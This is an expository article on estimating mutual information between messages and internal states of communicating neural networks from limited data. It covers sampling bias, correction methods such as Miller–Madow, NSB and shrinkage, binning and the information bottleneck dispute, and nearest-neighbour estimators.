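# Estimating mutual information between messages and internal states from limited data, and ruling out spurious structure

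## What does it mean for a message to carry information about an internal state?

Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Researchers who study communication between artificial neural networks use it to estimate how much a message reveals about the sender's or receiver's internal state. A message is any signal that one network passes to another, whether a symbol, a string of symbols or a vector of numbers. An internal state is a network's activations (the intermediate numbers in its computation) at a stated layer and time, or a variable computed from them. The networks may be small agents that develop a code from scratch, or language models that exchange text.

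Researchers have to estimate the mutual information between messages and internal states from a limited number of observed messages, and the estimate can be well above zero even when the two are unrelated. A real dependence may also concern something trivial, such as the brightness of a picture. The question of whether a message carries information about an internal state must also be stated carefully, because its most literal version has an answer that does not depend on what the messages are about.

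### The signalling game

The usual setting for these measurements is the signalling game, which the philosopher David Lewis introduced in 1969. In *Emergent Language* (2024), a survey of 181 publications, Peters, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues credit it with shaping the whole field. A sender observes a fact that the receiver cannot, and sends one of a fixed set of signals. The receiver observes only the signal and chooses an act. Both earn a reward if the act suits the fact. The signals have no meaning at the start. The smallest version in Freeborn's *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) has two equally likely facts, two signals and two acts. Two codes work perfectly: signal 0 for fact 0 and signal 1 for fact 1, or the reverse. A pair settles on one of them by chance as it learns.

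Neural networks add an internal state between the fact and the signal. In a game that Lazaridou and Baroni describe in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020), the sender's input is a pair of photographs, one of them marked as the target. Its layers turn the pictures into activations, from which it produces one symbol. The receiver gets the symbol and the same two photographs in random order, and must point to the target. The agents are trained only on the reward for pointing correctly. Some researchers replace the symbol with a continuous vector. Lazaridou and Baroni point out that the two agents then amount to a single large network, and the message is one of its layers of activations.

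A researcher can pair the message with any of several variables along this chain, and the choice determines what the result means. Pairing it with the sender's input, as Kharitonov, Chaabouni and colleagues did in *Entropy Minimization In Emergent Languages* (2019), measures how finely the code distinguishes inputs. The sender's internal state differs from its input because it can hold memories and plans that the current input doesn't contain, and can lack details that earlier layers discarded. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) discusses a measure called speaker consistency, which pairs the message with the sender's own next action and is high when an agent's messages predict its actions.

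On the other side of the channel, the receiver's internal state shows whether anything arrived. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, trained pairs of agents in which each agent held a private value, one of three, that its partner needed to know. They then trained a probe, a small model that predicts a property from activations, to recover the partner's value from an agent's hidden state. Before any message had arrived the probe was right 33.4% of the time, which is chance. After two rounds of messages it was right 99.9% of the time. (This is accuracy and not mutual information, but the question is the same.)

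Mutual information can also be measured between a message and the receiver's action. In *When Numbers Start Talking*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026) had language-model agents exchange strings of numbers before playing games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. They computed the mutual information between the most frequent number in a received message and the receiver's action. A large value for one of these pairs does not guarantee a large value for the others, since a receiver may ignore a highly informative message.

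### Entropy, mutual information and a table worked by hand

All of these measurements rest on entropy, the average uncertainty about a variable. For a message M that takes the value m with probability p(m), it is

H(M) = −Σ p(m) log p(m).

Witten (2018), in *A Mini-Introduction To Information Theory*, motivates the entropy formula by counting. Among long strings of N letters, only about 2 to the power N·H are likely to occur, so N·H binary digits are enough to identify which one did. Logarithms to base 2 give the entropy in bits and natural logarithms give it in nats; one bit is about 0.693 nats. Entropy is zero when a sender always emits the same symbol. For an alphabet of k symbols, its maximum is log k, reached when all the symbols are equally likely, so eight equally likely symbols have an entropy of 3 bits.

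Mutual information is the drop in entropy that comes from learning the other variable:

I(M;S) = H(M) − H(M|S) = H(M) + H(S) − H(M,S).

H(M|S) is the conditional entropy, the uncertainty about the message that remains on average for someone who knows the state S, and H(M,S) is the entropy of the two taken together. In terms of probabilities,

I(M;S) = Σ p(m,s) log [ p(m,s) / (p(m) p(s)) ].

The fraction compares how often a message and a state occur together with how often they would if they were independent. The sum is never negative and is zero only when M and S are independent. It is also symmetric in M and S, so it cannot show which influenced the other.

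Suppose a sender has two possible states, A and B, and two symbols, with these joint probabilities:

| | Symbol 0 | Symbol 1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| State B | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Total | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

If the symbol and the state were independent, every cell would hold 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Each cell with 0.4 contributes 0.4 × log₂(0.4/0.25) = 0.271 bits, and each cell with 0.1 contributes 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.25) = −0.132 bits. The four contributions add up to 0.278 bits, or 0.193 nats. A single cell's contribution can be negative, but the total cannot. The symbol removes little more than a quarter of the one bit of uncertainty about the state, even though someone who guessed the state from the symbol would be right four times in five.

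Conditional mutual information is what two variables share once a third, Z, is known:

I(M;S|Z) = H(M|Z) − H(M|S,Z).

The conditional mutual information given Z is the mutual information at each value of Z, averaged with weights p(z). Conditioning can lower the value. If a message and a state both vary only with time, they are dependent overall but independent at any fixed time. Conditioning can also raise the value, as an example from Lowe and colleagues shows. One agent always truthfully announces its next move, the payoffs change at random from round to round, and the partner always makes the best reply. In a simplified version, a coin flip decides each round whether the partner should match the announced move or do the opposite. If the two moves are equally common, each announcement is followed by each reply equally often, so the mutual information between message and reply is zero even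 though the partner uses every announcement. Given the result of the coin flip, the announcement determines the reply, and the conditional mutual information is one bit.

### Processing and relabelling

Processing a variable cannot add information about another variable. If a receiver's action A depends on the sender's state only through the message, then I(S;A) can be no larger than I(S;M). The proof in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Information measures* splits the information that message and action jointly hold about the state in two ways:

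I(S;M) + I(S;A|M) = I(S;A) + I(S;M|A).

The term I(S;A|M) is zero because the action adds no information about the state once the message is known. Since I(S;M|A) cannot be negative, the message carries at least as much information about the state as the action does.

Coarsening a variable is also a form of processing. When Buscemi and colleagues reduce a message of ten numbers to its most frequent number, the true mutual information with the action can only fall or stay the same. Even if the summary had zero mutual information with the action, the full message could still carry information about the action.

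The condition "only through the message" is easy to overlook. Kharitonov and colleagues trained agents on a game in which the sender's input is an 8-bit number, the receiver's input is the number's last few bits, and the receiver must output all eight. With four bits hidden from the receiver, the messages of successful senders had an entropy close to 4 bits, the minimum the task allows. The receiver's output nevertheless had close to 8 bits of information about the number. This is consistent with the theorem because the other four bits came from the receiver's own input.

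Relabelling a variable one-to-one leaves its mutual information with any other variable unchanged, because the relabelling can be reversed and neither step can add information. Mutual information therefore suits the study of invented codes, where the symbols are arbitrary, but two codes with equal mutual information may be useless to each other's receivers. In Wu and Xiao's experiment, no two of the ten independently trained sender-receiver pairs arrived at the same mapping from tokens to values. A token from its own partner raised a receiver's probability of the correct value from 0.334 to 0.803. Across 90 combinations of senders and receivers from different pairs, a token raised that probability by an average of 0.001.

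### The deterministic-message trap

Now take the question at face value and ask how much information the message carries about the sender's full internal state. At test time, researchers often have the sender emit its top-scoring symbol, with no randomness, so the state fixes the message. Then H(M|S) is zero, and

I(M;S) = H(M).

The state no longer appears in the answer. One sender's eight symbols might name eight kinds of object, while another's follow the last stored digits of some irrelevant activation. If each sender uses its eight symbols equally often, both score 3 bits. Kharitonov and colleagues state the same identity for the sender's input and use the two quantities interchangeably. That is legitimate for their purpose of measuring how much the code transmits, but it wouldn't help someone find out what the code is about.

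A language model usually draws each token at random from a distribution that its activations determine. The mutual information between that token and the full state is then H(M) minus the average entropy of the draw, which depends on how much noise the sampling adds and still not on content. Continuous messages have a further problem. Notes from MIT OpenCourseWare show that a variable that is not discrete has infinite mutual information with itself, so a continuous vector computed without noise from the state has, in theory, infinite mutual information with that state. On a computer, the value is finite and reflects the number of digits the machine stores. Using the receiver's full state instead does not solve the problem, because the mutual information is again H(M) if every message leaves a different trace in the receiver's activations.

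A useful measurement therefore names a feature of the state. Call the feature F, some variable computed from S, such as the object that the sender has recognised or the move it is about to make. For a deterministic sender the entropy of the message splits exactly:

H(M) = I(M;F) + H(M|F).

The first term on the right is information about the feature, and the second is everything else that makes the messages vary. In the number game with four hidden bits, the literal measurement gives about 4 bits for a working code, but it would also give 4 bits for a useless code that sent the half of the number the receiver already had. If the feature F is the hidden half, the first term is about 4 bits for the working code and zero for the useless one.

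Wu and Xiao include this kind of comparison in their definition of a token that refers to its sender. The token's mutual information with the sender's own value must far exceed its mutual information with the partner's value, and it did in all ten training runs. The token must also have close to zero mutual information with the sender's context (another input that varies between episodes), conditional on the sender's own value. Unlike the literal question, each of these tests concerns a specific variable and could have had a negative answer.

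### From probabilities to 400 observed pairs

The two-by-two table listed exact probabilities, but a researcher has only a sample. The researcher therefore needs an estimator, which is a rule that turns a sample into a guess at the true value. If a thousand laboratories each recorded the same number of rounds from the same two agents and applied the same rule, their answers would differ. The estimator's variance measures how widely the answers scatter around their average, and its bias is the gap between that average and the true value. Averaging the thousand answers removes most of the scatter but doesn't reduce the bias.

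Suppose a researcher records 400 rounds of a game in which the sender has 8 message symbols. For each round, the researcher reads from the sender's hidden activations which of 8 locations it is heading for, and uses that location as the class of the internal state. The 400 pairs of class and symbol go into a table of 64 cells, an average of 6.25 pairs per cell. The mutual information between class and symbol cannot exceed log₂ 8 = 3 bits. The same limit applies when neuroscientists play an animal eight sounds and try to decode from its neurons which one it heard, as in *Rapid and long-lasting improvements in neural discrimination of acoustic signals with passive familiarization*.

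If all classes are equally common, a perfect code would put about 50 pairs in each of eight cells and leave the other 56 empty. If the symbols were independent of the classes and also equally common, the expected count in every cell would be 6.25. The actual counts would be uneven, perhaps 3 in one cell and 10 in another, and the mutual information calculated from those frequencies would be above zero.

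## Why does a small sample show information that is not there?

The simplest way to calculate mutual information from a table of counts is the plug-in estimator, which divides each count by the number of rounds and puts the resulting frequencies into the formula. When messages and states are unrelated, its estimates are too high on average, and an example with two coins shows why.

Suppose that in each round, one fair coin flip sets a sender's symbol and a second, independent flip sets its internal state. A researcher records two rounds. With probability 1/4, both the symbol and the state change between rounds. Each symbol has then appeared with only one state, so the plug-in estimate of mutual information is one bit. Otherwise, at least one of the two stays the same, and the estimate is zero. The average estimate is therefore 0.25 bits, although the true value is zero. The plug-in estimate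 is never negative, so no underestimates offset the overestimates.

The error comes from underestimating the entropies. Each coin has a true entropy of 1 bit, but in half of all samples the two tosses agree and the estimated entropy is zero, so the average estimate is 0.5 bits. The two coins together have four equally likely outcomes and a true entropy of 2 bits, but the average estimate is only 0.75 bits. Mutual information is the sum of the separate entropies minus the joint entropy. On average, the sum is too low by 1 bit and the joint entropy is too low by 1.25 bits, so the estimated mutual information is too high by 0.25 bits.

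The same thing happens in larger tables. Entropy is a concave function of the probabilities, so the average entropy of several distributions is never more than the entropy of their average. Observed frequencies scatter around the true probabilities and are right on average, so the entropies computed from them are too low on average. The shortfall is largest for the joint table, because the same 400 rounds are spread over 64 cells there and only 8 in each margin. The formula subtracts the joint entropy, so the estimated information is too high on average. Ince, Schultz and Panzeri (2015), in *Estimating Information-Theoretic Quantities*, explain the same effect by noting that chance differences between the columns make the states look easier to tell apart than they are.

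### How large the bias is

Paninski (2003), in *Estimation of Entropy and Mutual Information*, derives the size of the shortfall for a table of m cells and N observations. He splits the error of the plug-in entropy into two parts. One part averages to zero. The other is −D, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the observed frequencies p̂ from the true probabilities p, a measure of distance between distributions that is never negative. If every cell holds many observations, then

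D ≈ ½ Σ (p̂ − p)² / p.

The observed frequency of a cell has variance p(1 − p)/N, so each cell adds (1 − p)/N to the average of the sum. The m cells together add (m − 1)/N, which makes the plug-in entropy too low by (m − 1)/(2N) nats on average. Miller published this result in 1955.

For mutual information, let Kx be the number of state classes and Ky the number of symbols. If the two variables are independent and every combination is possible, the joint table has KxKy cells, and the three shortfalls combine to

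bias ≈ [(KxKy − 1) − (Kx − 1) − (Ky − 1)] / (2N ln 2) = (Kx − 1)(Ky − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits.

With 8 classes, 8 symbols and 400 rounds, this is 49/554.5, or about 0.09 bits.

The chi-square test of independence for an 8-by-8 table also has 49 degrees of freedom. Multiplying the plug-in estimate in bits by 2N ln 2 gives the likelihood-ratio statistic G. If the variables are independent and the cells are well filled, G approximately follows a chi-square distribution with (Kx − 1)(Ky − 1) degrees of freedom. The mean of that distribution equals its degrees of freedom, which gives the same bias as before, and its spread gives the scatter of the estimates. With 49 degrees of freedom, 95% of values lie below 66.3, which corresponds to 0.12 bits for 400 rounds. An estimate of 0.10 bits from 400 rounds is therefore no evidence of a code. If a sender's symbols are unrelated to its destination, one sample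 in twenty will still give more than 0.12 bits. Averaging the estimates from twenty such senders would still give about 0.09 bits, which is the bias.

*Spatial—Molecular Information Analysis Based on Histopathological Geometry* (Tsuruyama, 2026) examines whether tissue cells near the edge of a tumour are more likely to carry a certain protein. In 2,000 simulations of 567 tissue cells with no dependence, the plug-in estimate averaged 0.00825 nats, although the true value was zero. The estimate from the same number of real cells was 0.0302 nats. The dependence passed a significance test, but a bias of the simulated size would account for more than a quarter of the measured value.

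The formula is only a first approximation. For 100 rounds it gives a bias of 0.35 bits. Paninski also gives an exact expression, which sums over every count a cell could have. For equally common classes and symbols, the exact bias is 0.42 bits. The approximation for D no longer holds because the 64 cells now have fewer than two observations each on average.

Ince and colleagues point out that the crucial quantity is the number of observations per state class divided by the number of possible messages. In their simulation, with 256 possible responses, the bias became negligible once this ratio reached 32. Reaching that ratio in the 8-by-8 example would take 256 rounds per class, or about 2,000 in all, and would leave a bias of just under 0.02 bits.

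### When every state occurs only once

Suppose the researcher records each internal state in full detail instead of sorting the states into eight classes, so that no state occurs twice in 400 rounds. Each state then appears with exactly one message, as it would with a deterministic sender, so the estimated mutual information equals the entropy of the observed messages. With eight equally common symbols, the estimate is 3 bits whether the sender uses a perfect code or picks symbols at random. Panzeri and Treves (1996), in *Analytical estimates of limited sampling biases in different information measures*, describe the same problem in recordings from neurons, where the estimate equals the entropy of the set of stimuli if all the responses differ.

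Messages can cause the problem as easily as states. In many of the codes researchers study, messages are sequences, and the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with length. With an alphabet of 10 symbols and a length of 5, there are 100,000 possible messages. If all are equally likely, 400 rounds contain on average 0.8 pairs of identical messages, so nearly every message occurs only once and seems to identify its state perfectly.

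The next table shows what happens if the researcher looks at only the first symbol of each message, then the first two, and so on. The states fall into eight equally common classes, and the messages are random, so the true mutual information is zero throughout. The averages come from Paninski's exact expression.

| Symbols used | Possible messages | Average estimate from 400 rounds |
|---|---|---|
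| 1 | 10 | 0.12 bits |
| 2 | 100 | 1.25 bits |
| 3 | 1,000 | 2.67 bits |
| 4 | 10,000 | 2.95 bits |
| 5 | 100,000 | 2.98 bits |

A researcher who accepted these numbers without correction would wrongly conclude that the second and third symbols carry most of the meaning. Ince and colleagues warn neuroscientists about the same mistake. A code based on the timing of a neuron's spikes has many more possible values than a code based on the number of spikes, so its estimated information has a larger bias, and timing may seem to matter when it does not.

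More data would reduce the bias, but by the first-order formula, getting it down to 0.1 bits for five-symbol messages would take about five million rounds.

### Subtracting the bias

The oldest correction, named after Miller and Madow, adds back the underestimated part of each entropy. The amount added is (m̂ − 1)/(2N) nats, where m̂ is the number of cells that contain at least one observation. This assumes that the sample has reached almost every possible cell. That is true in the 8-by-8 example with 400 rounds, and the correction removes nearly all of the bias. With 100 rounds, about 13 of the 64 cells are empty by chance, and the correction removes only about 0.26 of the 0.42 bits of bias.

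For very sparse data the correction is almost useless. Paninski shows that when observations are far fewer than cells, it raises the estimated entropy by only half a nat, however large the shortfall is. For mutual information, it can even move the estimate in the wrong direction. If every state occurs once, the corrections to the state entropy and the joint entropy are equal and cancel. Only the correction to the message entropy remains, so an estimate of 3 bits that may be entirely spurious rises to 3.01 bits.

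Panzeri and Treves improved on the count of cells. A cell can be empty by chance, or because the sender never uses that symbol in that state, and only cells of the first kind contribute to the bias. Let K(x) be the number of symbols that could occur with state class x. The bias is then approximately

[Σ K(x) − Ky − (Kx − 1)] / (2N ln 2) bits.

If all eight symbols can occur in all eight classes, the bracket is 64 − 8 − 7 = 49, as before. For a perfect code, each class has only one possible symbol, so the bracket is 8 − 8 − 7 = −7 and the plug-in estimate is 0.013 bits too low. Paninski makes the same point against the common claim that plug-in estimates are always too high. Subtracting 0.09 bits from the estimate for a perfect code would make it worse. So would subtracting the average estimate from shuffled data, because shuffling pairs symbols with states in which the sender never uses them.

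K(x) is unknown, so Panzeri and Treves estimate it separately for each class by trial and error. They test every candidate value from the number of symbols that have appeared with the class up to the size of the alphabet. For each candidate, they assume that this many symbols are possible and estimate the probability of each, giving a smaller share to those not yet seen. They then use these probabilities to calculate how many different symbols should have appeared in the available rounds. They keep the candidate for which this calculated number is closest to the number that did appear.

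In a test on simulated neurons with 16 stimuli, 16 response bins and many impossible combinations, the method needed about 16 trials per stimulus to reach a precision that took roughly 100 trials with a correction from shuffled data and 256 with no correction. So it works down to about one observation per possible message in each state class. Below that, the later terms of the series from which the formula is derived grow rapidly instead of shrinking, and the approximation fails. By this standard, 64 rounds are enough for an 8-by-8 table, but the five-symbol messages would need about 800,000.

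Even with the correction, cautious researchers set a minimum sample size. Wang and Huberman (2012), in *How Random are Online Social Interactions?*, used it to measure how well a person's last conversation partner on a review website predicts the next one, and they left out everyone with fewer than 1,000 recorded actions. (A related method estimates the information from halves and quarters of the data and extrapolates to an infinite sample.)

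### Pulling the table towards uniformity

Hausser and Strimmer (2008), in *Entropy inference and the James-Stein estimator*, correct the frequencies themselves, before any entropy is calculated. Their shrinkage estimator replaces each observed frequency p̂ by a compromise with a table of K equally likely cells:

λ/K + (1 − λ) p̂.

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1 and comes from the data:

λ = (1 − Σ p̂²) / [(N − 1) Σ (1/K − p̂)²],

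with any value above 1 cut back to 1. The numerator reflects how much the frequencies would vary from sample to sample, and the denominator how far they are from uniform. If the departures from uniformity are no larger than chance would produce, λ is close to 1. The method assumes that the number of possible cells is known.

In the 8-by-8 example with unrelated, equally common classes and symbols, λ is close to 1 and the estimate is correctly close to zero. For a perfect code with 50 rounds in each of eight cells, λ is only 0.02, but this still puts a little probability into each of the 56 cells that the code never uses and lowers the estimate from 3 bits to 2.82. When every observed pair is different, λ is always 1 and the estimate is exactly zero. The same 400 five-symbol messages can therefore give almost 3 bits with the plug-in estimator and zero with shrinkage, whether or not there is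 a code.

Hausser and Strimmer compared nine entropy estimators on distributions with 1,000 cells, using samples of 10 to 10,000 observations. The shrinkage estimator was among the three best in all four kinds of distribution they tried, while the plug-in and Miller–Madow estimators were the worst in three of the four. These results are good evidence about entropy but weaker evidence about mutual information, which is a difference between entropies. As Ince and colleagues stress, an error that is negligible relative to an entropy may be large relative to that difference, so researchers have to test a correction on mutual information itself.

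### Bayesian estimators

A Bayesian estimator starts with a prior, which specifies how plausible each possible table of probabilities is before any data arrive, and updates it with the counts. The usual choice is a Dirichlet prior, which amounts to adding β imaginary observations to every cell. Setting β to 1 looks neutral because it makes every table equally plausible.

Nemenman, Shafee and Bialek showed in *Entropy and Inference, Revisited* that a Dirichlet prior with a fixed β is far from neutral about entropy. With 1,000 cells, the entropy can be anything from 0 to about 10 bits, yet almost all the tables that a given β makes plausible have nearly the same entropy. The standard deviation of the entropy under the prior is never much more than 0.6 bits, and for most values of β it is far smaller. Choosing β therefore almost determines the estimate in advance, and only a large sample can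 overcome that choice. The error bars are misleading too, because, as *Bayesian Entropy Estimation for Countable Discrete Distributions* (2013) notes, they are narrow because the prior is narrow and not because the data provide strong evidence.

The NSB estimator, a remedy proposed by Nemenman and colleagues, uses all values of β at once. It calculates the expected entropy for each β given the counts, then averages these entropies using weights with two factors. The first factor makes all entropies from zero to the maximum about equally plausible in advance. The second measures how well each β predicts the observed counts. The important evidence is coincidences, meaning observations that fall in the same cell. Many coincidences in a small sample suggest that a few cells hold most of the probability and that the entropy is low.

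In tests on typical distributions with 1,000 cells, the error fell to about 10% with only 30 observations. This is possible because the method estimates one number, not the whole distribution. The method fails if no β predicts the counts clearly better than the rest, because the answer is then very uncertain. It also fails if the best β is close to zero, because the result is then the plug-in estimate again. It can also go wrong for distributions unlike any that the prior makes plausible.

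A 10% error in an entropy estimate is also more serious when the aim is to estimate mutual information. In the 8-by-8 example with no dependence, the joint entropy is 6 bits, so a 10% error is 0.6 bits, several times the bias that needed correcting. The usual procedure estimates the three entropies separately, and the counts may favour a different β for each. *Estimating the Mutual Information Between Two Discrete, Asymmetric Variables with Limited Samples* (Hernández and Samengo, 2019) points out that the three estimates can then be incompatible, and the resulting information can be negative. Still, when Ince and colleagues compared corrections on eight simulated neurons responding to 13 stimuli, NSB was especially effective for the information as well.

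### One variable well sampled, the other poorly

Hernández and Samengo's own estimator is for cases like the five-symbol messages, where one variable has a few values, all common, and the other has many. It avoids estimating the entropy of the larger variable by treating mutual information as the average distance between the distribution of states for each message and the overall distribution. Their prior has a single parameter, also called β, for how widely the distributions for individual messages scatter around the overall one. A large β means that all messages go with nearly the same mix of states, and so carry little information.

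A case with two equally common states, left and right, shows how the data determine β. A message that occurs once is no help, because it has to go with one state or the other whether or not there is a code. A message that occurs twice can go with the same state both times or with two different states. Let f be the fraction of twice-seen messages that went with two different states. If messages and states are unrelated, f should be about 1/2. If each message has a fixed state, f is zero. When no message occurs more than twice, the best-fitting value is

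β = f / (½ − f),

and β is infinite if f is 1/2 or more. Suppose 100 messages occurred twice and 25 of them went with different states. Then f is 1/4 and β is 1, which corresponds to about 0.44 bits out of a possible 1 bit. If 50 of the 100 had gone with different states, the estimate would have been close to zero.

The method needs some messages to repeat, which starts to happen when the number of observations is around the square root of the effective number of messages. For 100,000 equally likely messages, that is about 316 observations, so 400 rounds are barely enough. 5,000 rounds would give about 125 repeated pairs and are far more practical to collect than the five million rounds the plug-in estimator would need.

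In the first test, with a joint distribution of about 800 effective states, the estimator had low bias with only about 120 observations. Its bias also stayed low when the true information was close to zero, where the plug-in and NSB estimates were too high. A third test used messages of three sharply different kinds, which no single β can describe. The estimator had some bias in that test but still did better than the alternatives. It works only if the large variable has many more values than the small one, so it is not useful for an 8-by-8 table.

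### Why no correction works for every distribution

All of these methods make up for missing data with an assumption, and Paninski proved that this is unavoidable. If the number of observations N grows no faster than m^(1 − α), where m is the number of cells and α is a fixed positive number, then no estimator converges to the true entropy for every distribution as m grows. A similar result holds for mutual information.

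The proof uses the fact that when N is about the square root of m, hardly any cell receives more than two observations. Entropy doesn't depend on the cells' labels, so the only useful information in the data is how many cells occurred never, once and twice. Distributions with different entropies can produce practically the same three numbers, and no formula can then distinguish them. The NSB estimator's success with 30 observations in 1,000 cells doesn't contradict the theorem, because the theorem concerns the worst case and the tests used distributions that suited the method.

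Paninski found a different problem when N and m grow in proportion, for instance when there is always one observation per cell. The plug-in estimator, the Miller–Madow estimator and the jackknife, which leaves out one observation at a time, then stay biased however large N gets, while their scatter shrinks to zero. Repeated estimates will therefore agree closely on a wrong value, and standard confidence intervals will be much too narrow. Paninski constructed a better estimator for this case by minimising a bound on the largest possible error. In a test with 50 observations and 200 cells, its worst error in estimating entropy was about half that of the jackknife and a fifth that of the plug-in.

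The other option is to group the messages or states and estimate the mutual information from the groups. Grouping cannot add information, so an accurate value for the groups is a lower bound on the value for the full variables. A researcher with 400 rounds of five-symbol messages could use only the first symbol, which gives 80 cells and a bias small enough to correct. Paninski's analysis requires the researcher to choose the groups before seeing the data. Trying many groupings and keeping the one with the highest estimate would favour chance patterns and bring the upward bias back.

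## How is information estimated when the internal state is a long vector of numbers?

A hidden layer's activations form a vector of tens to thousands of real numbers, and two rounds of a game almost never produce the same vector. Counting how often each state occurs doesn't help, because almost every state occurs only once. An estimator has to treat similar states as evidence about one another, and the methods differ mainly in how they do this.

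Suppose a researcher records 400 rounds, each with one of eight symbols and the 64 activations of the receiver's hidden layer a few steps after the symbol arrived. Those activations also depend on the receiver's own observations, so they may no longer carry information about the symbol. The true mutual information between the symbol and the activations lies between 0 and 3 bits.

### Bins and clusters

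Binning divides the range of each activation into intervals and replaces the activation with the number of its interval. This makes the states discrete, so the plug-in formula applies. With b bins for each of d activations there are b^d possible states, so even two bins for each of 64 activations give about 1.8 × 10^19, and nearly every observed state may still be unique. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) found this problem in an image classifier in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*. With two bins per neuron, the binned entropy of every layer stayed close to 9.21 nats throughout training, which is the natural logarithm of 10,000, the number of test images.

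Bin width also matters for a single activation. Ross (2014), in *Mutual Information between Discrete and Continuous Data Sets*, sorted a real-valued variable into bins with equal numbers of points. With one point per bin, the estimate equals the entropy of the discrete variable, and with all the points in one bin it is zero. Some width in between gives the right answer, but we can't tell which from the data. In tests with 10,000 points, the best bins held about 100 points for one distribution and about 600 for another.

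Clustering keeps the number of cells small by sorting whole vectors into a few groups of similar states. With eight clusters, the 400 rounds would again give an 8-by-8 table. The true mutual information between messages and clusters is a lower bound on that between messages and full states, and the usual bias corrections apply if the clustering algorithm does not use the messages. However, clusters reflect the largest differences between states, so they may entirely miss a symbol's effect if it changes only a few activations slightly.

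### The information bottleneck dispute

When the message is one of eight symbols, a bad choice of bins gives a wrong estimate, but one that still lies between 0 and 3 bits. When both variables are continuous and one determines the other, the true mutual information can be infinite, and the choice of bins then determines the estimate. This happened in a dispute about how deep networks learn.

In 2015, Tishby and Zaslavsky proposed the information bottleneck account, in which each layer of a network learns to keep the information in its input about the correct answer and discard the rest. Two years later, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby tracked the mutual information between the input X and a layer's activations during training. It rose in a short "fitting" phase and then fell in a long "compression" phase. They suggested that compression explains why trained networks do well on new examples.

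Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, repeated the experiment on a small network with 4,096 equally likely inputs, dividing the range of each activation from −1 to 1 into 30 equal bins. Compression appeared when the neurons used the tanh function, which flattens out at −1 and 1. When the researchers switched to ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, the information in the ReLU layers rose throughout training.

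They explained the difference with a single neuron. It multiplies a Gaussian input X by a weight w and applies tanh, and the researcher bins the result to get T. Since X determines T, the mutual information I(X;T) is just the entropy of T. When w is small, all the activations lie near zero and fill only a few bins. As w grows, they spread over more bins and the entropy rises. When w is very large, nearly all of them lie close to −1 or 1, so they fill two bins and the entropy falls to about 1 bit. Weights usually grow during training, so the measured information first rises and then falls. The neuron loses no information during that fall, because tanh is one-to-one and the exact activation still identifies the input. The true mutual information is infinite for every nonzero w.

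When Saxe and colleagues made the bins narrower near −1 and 1, where many activations lie, most layers no longer showed compression. When they used the computer's full precision, most layers stayed at 12 bits, the base-2 logarithm of 4,096. Goldfeld and colleagues give the general rule for networks without noise whose activation functions are strictly increasing. The mutual information between input and layer is infinite for continuous inputs. For a finite set of inputs, it equals the entropy of the inputs for almost any weights. The falling curves therefore could not have shown a fall in mutual information.

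Goldfeld and colleagues found that the binned estimate does measure clustering, meaning how tightly a layer groups the inputs it treats alike. To get a finite quantity that depends on the network, they trained networks that add Gaussian noise to every neuron's output. Noise makes nearby activations hard to tell apart, so information falls when a layer moves its inputs closer together. This compression occurred in a noisy tanh network with 97% test accuracy. When they constrained the weights so that few neurons reached the flat parts of tanh, the compression disappeared and accuracy was 98%, which is evidence against the idea that good performance requires compression. A noisy network with no nonlinear function also compressed, so the flat parts of tanh are not the only cause.

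Adding noise only for the analysis leaves a problem, because the result depends on the scale of the activations. In an example from Saxe and colleagues, a network multiplies its input by one weight and then by another. Dividing the first weight by 10 and multiplying the second by 10 leaves the output unchanged. Suppose the input has variance 1, the first weight is 1, and the analyst adds noise with standard deviation 0.1 to the intermediate value. The intermediate value, with noise added, then carries ½ log₂(1 + 1/0.01), or 3.3 bits, of information about the input. After the rescaling, it carries only 0.5 bits.

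In *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, Nothnagel and Geiger (2026) avoided infinite values by studying neurons whose output is 0 or 1. The plug-in estimate still cannot exceed log₂ N for N inputs, and a layer of d neurons has 2^d possible patterns. They estimate that 10,000 images are enough for layers of up to about ten neurons. Within that limit, most of their 375 trained networks compressed. The rank correlation between a layer's information about the input and the network's accuracy ranged from −0.76 to 0.86, depending on the task and the architecture. Compression in these small networks is therefore not a general sign that a network will do well on new data.

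When agents exchange continuous vectors, a value in bits also means little without the bin width or noise level used to estimate it, unless the channel itself adds noise.

### Nearest neighbours

Where points are dense, a point's neighbours are close, so distances can replace bins. Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger, in *Estimating Mutual Information*, turned this into the standard method for two continuous variables, known as KSG. For N pairs (x, y) and a small whole number k, it works as follows:

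1. For each pair, find its k-th nearest neighbour among the other pairs. The distance between two pairs is the distance between their x values or between their y values, whichever is larger. Call the distance to that neighbour ε.
2. Count the other pairs whose x value is closer than ε, and call this number n_x. Count n_y in the same way.
3. Average over all the pairs:

I(X;Y) ≈ ψ(k) + ψ(N) − ⟨ψ(n_x + 1) + ψ(n_y + 1)⟩ nats.

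The angle brackets stand for the average, and ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers and corrects for chance when counts are small. Each pair therefore contributes roughly log [kN / (n_x n_y)]. Suppose N is 400 and k is 4, and 40 pairs are close in x and 40 in y. If the variables were independent, about 40 × 40/400 = 4 pairs would be close in both. This matches the 4 found, so the contribution is about zero. If only 20 pairs were close in each variable, about 1 pair would be close in both by chance. Since 4 are found, the contribution is about log₂ 4, or 2 bits.

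The method is equivalent to estimating three entropies and combining them. Each estimate treats the density of points as constant within the distance ε, which is never quite true. Using the same ε for all three makes much of the error cancel, whereas three separate estimates with the same k would use three different distances. For independent variables the errors seem to cancel completely, since Kraskov and colleagues found an average estimate of zero in every case they tried, though they could not prove that this always holds. Unlike the plug-in estimate, a KSG estimate can be negative. A second version of the method uses a rectangle around each point instead of a square, which suits vectors with many dimensions better.

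A larger k reduces the scatter but increases ε, which makes the assumption of constant density less accurate. Kraskov and colleagues recommend a k of 2 to 4 for measuring information. For testing independence, where the systematic error seems to vanish, they allow values up to about half of N.

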